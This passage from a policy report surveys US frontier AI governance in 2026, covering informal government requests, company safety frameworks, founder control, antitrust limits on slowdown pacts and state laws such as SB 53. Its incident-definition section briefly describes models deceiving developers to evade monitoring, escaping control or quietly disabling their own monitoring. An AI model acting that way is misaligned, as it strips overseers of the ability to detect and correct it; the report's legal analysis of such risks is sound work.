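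The same pressure might produce a clearer system. By 2 July the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

CAISI, Commerce's testing office, has older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It signed them in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and they gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. But they let government scientists gain experience with several generations of models, which proved useful in June, when Anthropic cited CAISI researchers' opinion of its safeguards. Trump's June order, however, gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency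 (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and gave Commerce only a consulting role.

### A request to stop research

In December 2026 the government apparently went beyond asking for early access. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a Digg summary of a New York Times report. While testing unreleased models, the companies had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government first.

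In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

This is probably the best case for an informal request. Publishing a formal order could have shown attackers where to look, and a public rulemaking would have taken months. An order would also have been legally weak. According to the institute's survey, courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restrained speech in advance. An order to keep new mathematics secret would be open to the same challenge.

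A request avoids that challenge, but it also binds nobody else. That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argued against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause by two American developers would mainly delay the people most likely to warn the public.

### Promises that companies make to themselves

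Much of what the public knows about how developers manage severe risks comes from the developers' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company described the dangerous capabilities it would test for and the safeguards it would apply if it found them.

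The companies have kept some of these commitments and loosened others.

| Date | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google | Late: it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, despite earlier pledges to publish one for major models, and issued a short one about three weeks later |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Weakened: it said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks |
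| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Weakened: it narrowed the range of insiders against whom it had to protect its model weights |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Kept: it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards its policy required for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Strengthened: it added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tests for |
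| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped: it gave up its 2023 promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities |

Anthropic justified the last change by arguing that a developer that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals. OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on the same logic. This reasoning makes private promises least reliable when competition is most intense, which is when the public needs them most. A rule that bound every developer would remove that justification, at least within one country.

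Vague wording can weaken a commitment too. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Ambiguity will usually favour the company when it writes the rule, interprets it and decides whether it has complied.

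*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, concludes that all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their commitments over two years, with no outside standard to stop them. That is broadly fair, but some revision is useful. Google added a category for a risk that its first framework had missed, and companies would probably make fewer commitments if they could never loosen them.

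The September accord added outside audits to these promises but no way to enforce them. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency best placed to act if a company misleads customers about its safety promises.

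### "Presidential regulation"

Meyer and Sitaraman call this style of government "presidential regulation" and, as Ramzanali and Lenhart report, criticize it as opaque, unaccountable and unstable. The events of 2026 support this criticism, most clearly on stability. Between February and June, officials threatened to commandeer Anthropic's technology as essential to national security and labelled the company a security risk. According to press reports that Lin cites, they also began using its Mythos model at the NSA. They then barred every foreigner from that model's successor. No statute changed during those months. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes companies trying to navigate "personalities and broader politics" as much as policy, and reports a quarrel between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over who should lead. Before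 the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using to assess models. According to Gao, nobody there had sole charge of the subject.

Defenders of informal action can reply that it is fast and flexible. OpenAI limited its release within days of a request, while Congress has spent years failing to pass a frontier AI statute. Officials can tailor a request to one model and withdraw it once the danger passes, whereas a mistaken statute may last for decades. Companies benefit too. HSF Kramer advised businesses that cooperation might bring quicker and better results than a lawsuit, and Anthropic got its models back in 18 days, while its case against the Pentagon has lasted nine months.

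Acting quickly helps when a model is about to be released, but it does not require secrecy. The institute's survey describes how Commerce handled advanced chips. On 26 August 2022, it sent Nvidia a private letter that immediately restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later, it published a general rule on exports to China that other companies could read and plan around. When Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay just within the limits, Commerce announced a stricter rule in October 2023 and waived the usual 30-day wait so the rule could take effect within days. Officials acted about as quickly as they did against Anthropic, but they also published a standard. In the Anthropic case, Commerce lifted the controls after the June letter without publishing a rule.

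## Corporate and competition law as limits on founders

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards to match a rival, without needing government approval. Corporate law determines who, if anyone, inside each company can overrule or dismiss the person who makes such decisions. Competition law limits what the heads of rival companies can agree to do.

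### Who controls the companies

The filings and governing documents of six leading AI developers show several different arrangements for who controls them, although critics often describe the industry as run by its founders.

| Company | Who started its AI work | Who runs the company | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who set up a research lab in 2013 under the scientist Yann LeCun | Zuckerberg | In effect only Zuckerberg, who has about 60% of the votes |
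| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, who founded it as xAI in 2023 | Musk | Only the holders of a class of shares that Musk dominates |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others, in 2015 | Altman | The board, which a nonprofit appoints |
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues, in 2021 | Dario Amodei | The board, most of which a trust elects |
| Google | Researchers at Google Brain, and the founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 | Sundar Pichai | The board, though Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes |
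| Microsoft | No single founder | Satya Nadella | The board, which shareholders elect with one vote per share |

Founders run four of the six companies, but only Zuckerberg and Musk personally hold enough votes to be safe from dismissal. Google's founders kept voting control but gave up day-to-day management in 2019. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and now its chair, works for a company that others control. Microsoft's founders no longer hold voting control or manage the company.

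### How a minority holding becomes a majority

Founders usually keep control through super-voting shares, which typically carry 10 or 20 votes each, while ordinary shares carry one (Fortune, 2026). If a company has 100 shares and its founder owns ten that carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90. The founder therefore holds 53% of the vote while owning a tenth of the company.

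SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in early 2026, is an example of a founder holding voting control through dual-class shares. It filed to go public in May. According to investingLive (2026), Musk held 12.3% of its Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten, giving him 85.1% of the votes.

| | All shares | All votes | Musk's shares | Musk's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
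| Class A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 123 | 123 |
| Class B | 856 | 8,560 | 801 | 8,010 |
| Total | 1,856 | 9,560 | 924 (49.8%) | 8,133 (85.1%) |

By this calculation, Musk had just under half of the shares. Fortune (2026) gives lower figures, 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, but under both estimates Musk can win any ordinary shareholder vote on his own.

SpaceX added other protections. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter to the company that Class B holders would elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share existed (CII, 2026). Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Wang and Binnie point out that this is unusual even among founder-led companies, whose boards normally keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

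Investors have often done well out of such arrangements. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns may explain why shareholders tolerate founder control, but they do not benefit people who own no shares and might be harmed by what the company builds.

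### Duties that run to the company

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. Courts rarely second-guess an informed and honest business decision, even if the result is disastrous.

Directors can be liable if they make no effort to monitor a risk at the centre of the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. A shareholder in a frontier developer could make the same argument if its board had no way of learning that agents had escaped from a test.

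Damages for breach of these duties go to the company, not to the outsiders it harms. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring separate claims. Corporate law helps outsiders when harming them is expensive for the company, because careful directors will then try to avoid it. But loyalty to shareholders gives directors a reason to take a risk that would enrich shareholders if it succeeded, when most of the possible loss would fall on outsiders.

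Founders also have some choice over which state's rules apply. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, shortly after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla (a higher court restored it in 2025). A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock (up to $30 billion for a company worth $1 trillion) before they can sue directors on its behalf.

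Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This balancing requirement lets directors give up profit for safety with less fear of a lawsuit. But the public can enforce very little of it, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over the balance, and directors satisfy their duty with any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

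Going public made such a suit easier to bring. To sue, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of its shares, which was about $19 billion worth at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83. The shareholders would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible director could have struck the balance that Anthropic's board did.

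A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk registered xAI as one in Nevada in 2023 and dropped the status the following year.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a charity, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. After the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%.

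States supervise charitable assets, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring. They agreed not to in return for commitments that go further than most frontier AI legislation. On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee at the nonprofit can order changes and stop a model's release. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

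Two state attorneys general used existing law to secure a power to halt releases, but a committee inside OpenAI holds that power. Almost the same people sat on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company when the restructuring took effect. The undertakings also depend on OpenAI having started as a charity, so no attorney general could have demanded them from Meta.

OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power to dismiss a founder can be weak in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman had no controlling block of shares, but investors and staff stood to lose so much from his departure that the board could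 not withstand their pressure.

Musk tried to use the courts to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity, to which he had given $38 million in its first years, into a moneymaking business. In May 2026 a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

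OpenAI had argued that the time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. The verdict therefore did not establish that OpenAI had treated its charitable assets lawfully. It left the attorneys general best placed to enforce the mission, which a rival who waited years to complain could not be relied on to do. Musk announced an appeal.

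### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. When the company went public in November 2026, its seven founders received one jointly held Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits. Together they also own roughly a tenth of the company through ordinary shares, about 240 million each. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the Class F share would keep them in control even if they gave away nearly all of that equity. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

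However, general voting power elects only three of the seven directors. The Trust elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so the founders cannot choose the whole board. If the founders disagree over how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. SpaceX's charter gives public shareholders no comparable protections.

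The Trust is harder to assess because its agreement is not public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. The Trust operates in humanity's long-term interest, but humanity cannot take a negligent trustee to court as the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

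Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds lend the second point some support. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may well be good judges of character and risk, but they would depend on others to judge whether a model was safe.

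Vacant board seats also affect who controls the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in October that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust could have gained a majority at any time by filling the seat. It has formal power over Amodei, but nobody has seen it use that power against him.

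### What investors learn

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose risks that would matter to investors, and buyers can sue if its registration statement misleads them. This disclosure requirement is one of the few in federal law that compel frontier AI developers to publish anything. In its October filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum that disclosure will restrain dangerous companies. She says the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop a company from going public if it hides the danger, and investors will refuse to buy if the company admits it. Anthropic tested her second claim. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the price had risen to $88.91 by the close of trading on 20 November.

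A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, however much damage the company does, so the buyers were not necessarily reckless. The commission checks whether a company has disclosed its risks but does not decide whether they are acceptable. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Even a fuller warning would have been addressed to potential investors, and a developer that stays private need not publish one.

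### Competition law and concentration

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, can stop mergers that would substantially reduce competition and punish a dominant company for excluding rivals. It does not prohibit a company from being large or one person from holding 85% of the votes.

Competition law has had mostly marginal effects on AI. In 2024, in its case over Google's internet search monopoly, the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The department dropped that demand the next year, but the judge barred Google from signing exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, to keep it from repeating with chatbots what it had done with search.

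Google still owned about 13.4% of Anthropic after the November flotation, and Amazon owned 14.6%, Zinner reports. Both compete with Anthropic and sell it computing power. Their shares carry no general vote, which limits their influence over the board and generally exempts such purchases from advance review by the antitrust agencies. But Google has promised Anthropic conditional financing, and a supplier that can withhold money or chips can have influence without votes. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contracts this way.

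### Competition law and an agreement to slow down

Competition law may also stop developers from agreeing to be more cautious. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification, and judge others by their effects on competition. Plaintiffs who win recover three times their losses.

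On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly expressed broad agreement that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers nationwide, allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money.

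The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement, not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation. They will have difficulty proving that there was an agreement. Courts require more than parallel conduct, and four executives who praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. This suggests that no agreement was yet in effect, though a plaintiff might call it an offer to make one.

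Amodei had already written that the government need not take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did "not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin.

Which of them is right depends on what the companies want to do.

| What developers might do | Antitrust risk |
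|---|---|
| Warn each other about a jailbreak or a dangerous capability | Low. In 2014 the federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem |
| Write a common safety test that anyone may use | Usually low, if they do not use it to exclude rivals |
| Lobby together for a law that would slow everyone | Very low, because the First Amendment protects petitioning the government |
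| Agree not to train or release models above a certain capability | High, because the agreement limits what customers can buy |

The last row raises the problem the Supreme Court considered in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception. Developers could reply that a pause on unsafe models improves the product, as a safety standard does. That would be a reasonable argument, but few company lawyers would risk triple damages by relying on it.

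The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Only one of the seven whose answers it printed in November was open to an exemption. Most of the others opposed one but thought agency guidance would help. Two pointed to business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. Several doubted that Congress would write a sensible exemption, and one said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another concluded that the best policy would be ex ante regulation of AI.

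Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins also thinks that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). The request has also found little support in Washington, although senators had sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In September Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

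The experts have the stronger argument about conversations between competing developers. Guidance could easily protect warnings and shared tests, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the agencies are already revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. But antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down, and Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause because it did not want to stop alone. An exemption would remove the legal risk, but it would let a few executives decide how fast the technology develops. A statute that set the same limit for every developer would also remove the risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and it would make elected officials responsible for the limit.

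### Founders and the people who write the rules

Executives who cannot agree on limits among themselves can still try to influence those that officials set. American law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on. Meta reported spending more than $24 million in 2024. The disclosure rules are weaker for founders themselves, because an employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time. A chief executive who calls the president falls well below that threshold. The public learned from the press, not from any register, that Zuckerberg called Trump and reportedly argued against a national AI regulator, and that calls were reportedly made about the June executive order.

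Campaign money is easier to trace but nearly impossible to cap, because the Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump. In 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The companies are partly spending against one another, which makes it harder for any of them to dictate the rules, but it also means that both sides of the debate about AI companies rely on the industry's money.

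Several founders have asked for regulation, though not always consistently. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and in September 2026 he welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements. Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, while OpenAI opposed it. Hassabis has also proposed a self-regulatory body.

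Officials distrust AI companies' requests for regulation for contradictory reasons. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Trump asked why they would want regulation that, in his view, would bankrupt them. A founder may sincerely fear the technology and still prefer rules that suit their own company. Officials can judge a proposed rule by asking who would have to change their conduct, without settling which motive is stronger.

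### Regulating the company instead of the model

If control of a few companies matters so much, a statute could regulate the companies themselves, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The law would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Financial regulators already work this way, supervising a bank or an insurer as a whole because its products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

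The main alternative is to cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which SB 1047 set at 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

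Training compute is also hard to measure. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data. The problem gets worse when developers use one model to help design a more efficient one, because the second might need too little computing power to fall under a law that covered the first. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

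A rule that applies to the whole company would also cover what happens before and around a release, such as insider sabotage or the protection of research secrets. It could require secure testing, which was the weak point in the Hugging Face intrusion, regardless of how a model was trained.

Spending is a proxy too, and a trigger based on it can miss a small company that copies a leading model cheaply or finds a much more efficient method. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a continuing role for rules about models and uses, but their trigger works best while frontier development stays expensive. It would also need to combine the spending of related companies, or a founder with several businesses could divide the spending among them.

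Federal banking regulators can remove a bank's officers for serious misconduct, whoever owns the shares, and the officer can appeal to a court. Corporate law provides no such power at SpaceX or Meta. Congress could give an AI regulator the same power over the officers of frontier developers. Without it, officials could fine SpaceX or Meta for breaking a safety rule, but Musk and Zuckerberg would each still decide whether to stay in charge.

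## State laws and federal bills in the United States

Three states now require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, though no American official can remove the head of a frontier developer. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. These statutes require developers to hand over some information without being asked, whereas officials who used general law to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion could demand documents only after they learned that something had gone wrong.

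### What the three statutes require

Dunne (2026) describes the laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California contributed transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed or operated in New York | Same thresholds |
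| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, register, and pay for a state oversight office | As in California, plus registration and fees |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
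| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must address. They include how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using a model inside the company. Including internal use extends the duty to models that nobody outside the company has bought or tried, which consumer protection law may not cover.

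SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This removes the need to show that a promise about research mattered to consumers, which is difficult under older deception law.

California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but in both states the penalty clause applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup that trained a very large model and concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause.

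New York's main addition is a permanent office in its Department of Financial Services. Developer fees will fund the office, which can write rules as well as enforce the statute, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The power to write rules may matter more than the shorter deadline, since the office could update the duties without new legislation. The office can also pass incident reports to other agencies, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. Universities doing academic research are exempt, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

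The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to file a statement of who owns it before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. Elon Musk, who by one estimate holds just under half of SpaceX's shares, might therefore not be named.

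### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, and New York's definition follows theirs. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
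3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. The deception does not count if it happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft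 if a human did it.

The statutes exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government, including the Pentagon's lawful use of a model. They also do not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

California's whistleblower rules use a second, wider definition of an incident. It covers foundation models of any size, and it counts theft of a model's weights even if the theft damages only property. The wider definition affects which employees the law protects, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen what the company has to report. An engineer in another department who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

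The deadlines also start at different moments. In California a developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". In Illinois the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York also uses a reasonable belief standard. The difference matters most when a model behaves deceptively, because a company may need weeks of investigation to decide whether the behaviour shows a materially increased risk. A Californian developer could argue that it has not discovered an incident until it finishes investigating.

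The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, defined incidents differently from the state laws. It did not require an incident to cause death, injury or property loss, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it might have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. But the draft left out deception of the developer, so a model that quietly disabled its own monitoring could have triggered the state duties but not the federal one.

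### Enforcement so far

SB 53 was the only one of the three in force during 2026, and California's attorney general does not appear to have collected any penalty under it. At least two events could have tested it. If the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI broke the law in February, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The other was the Hugging Face intrusion, but a state official considered it below the reporting threshold, and the attorney general sued under older doctrines.

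Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature anonymized annual summaries.

Even if a developer obeys the law by reporting something alarming truthfully and on time, the report might not lead to any action. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken the law.

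### Whether the laws say how safe a model must be

The most common criticism of these statutes, which describes the law correctly, is that developers must publish and follow their own standards, but no legislature has specified how safe a model has to be. An analysis for the California State Assembly explained that developers would have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could meet this requirement by disclosing that it does not manage them.

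SB 53 lets companies set different thresholds for withholding a model. One company could promise to withhold any model that could help a novice make a known toxin, while another could promise to withhold only a model that could design a new pathogen by itself. Both frameworks would satisfy the law, and the second company could release a model that the first would have to withhold. Either company could also loosen its promise later. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising to pause training would be lawful under SB 53 as long as the company published the change and a justification within 30 days. Legal advisers also have a reason to recommend vague frameworks, because vague commitments are hard to violate.

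Legislators in both California and New York considered stricter rules than the ones that became law. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended text, repeals that version and substitutes one much closer to the law California enacted. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law has lower fines and does not include whistleblower rules or require outside audits.

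Defenders answer that nobody yet knows what the standard should be. John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers disclosure to technical mandates or approval before release, because disclosure leaves companies room to experiment. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's and argues that SB 53 eases it by producing evidence for later laws.

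This is a good argument for reporting duties, because near misses reveal a risk much sooner than disasters do. But SB 53 mostly leaves out near misses. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception that demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. If the purpose of the law is to collect evidence, its definition of an incident is a more serious flaw than its lack of standards. Legislators could fix the definition without knowing how safe a model should be.

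Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* interprets SB 53 more generously, as turning catastrophic risk into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate, but the text does not go that far. The legislature declared in a statement of findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not require them to do so. The law could still influence negligence suits, where plaintiffs struggle to show what a careful developer does. SB 53 preserves existing remedies, so an injured person could cite the company's own framework, or a rival's stricter one, as evidence of reasonable precautions. A defendant with a weak framework would argue that it had followed that framework.

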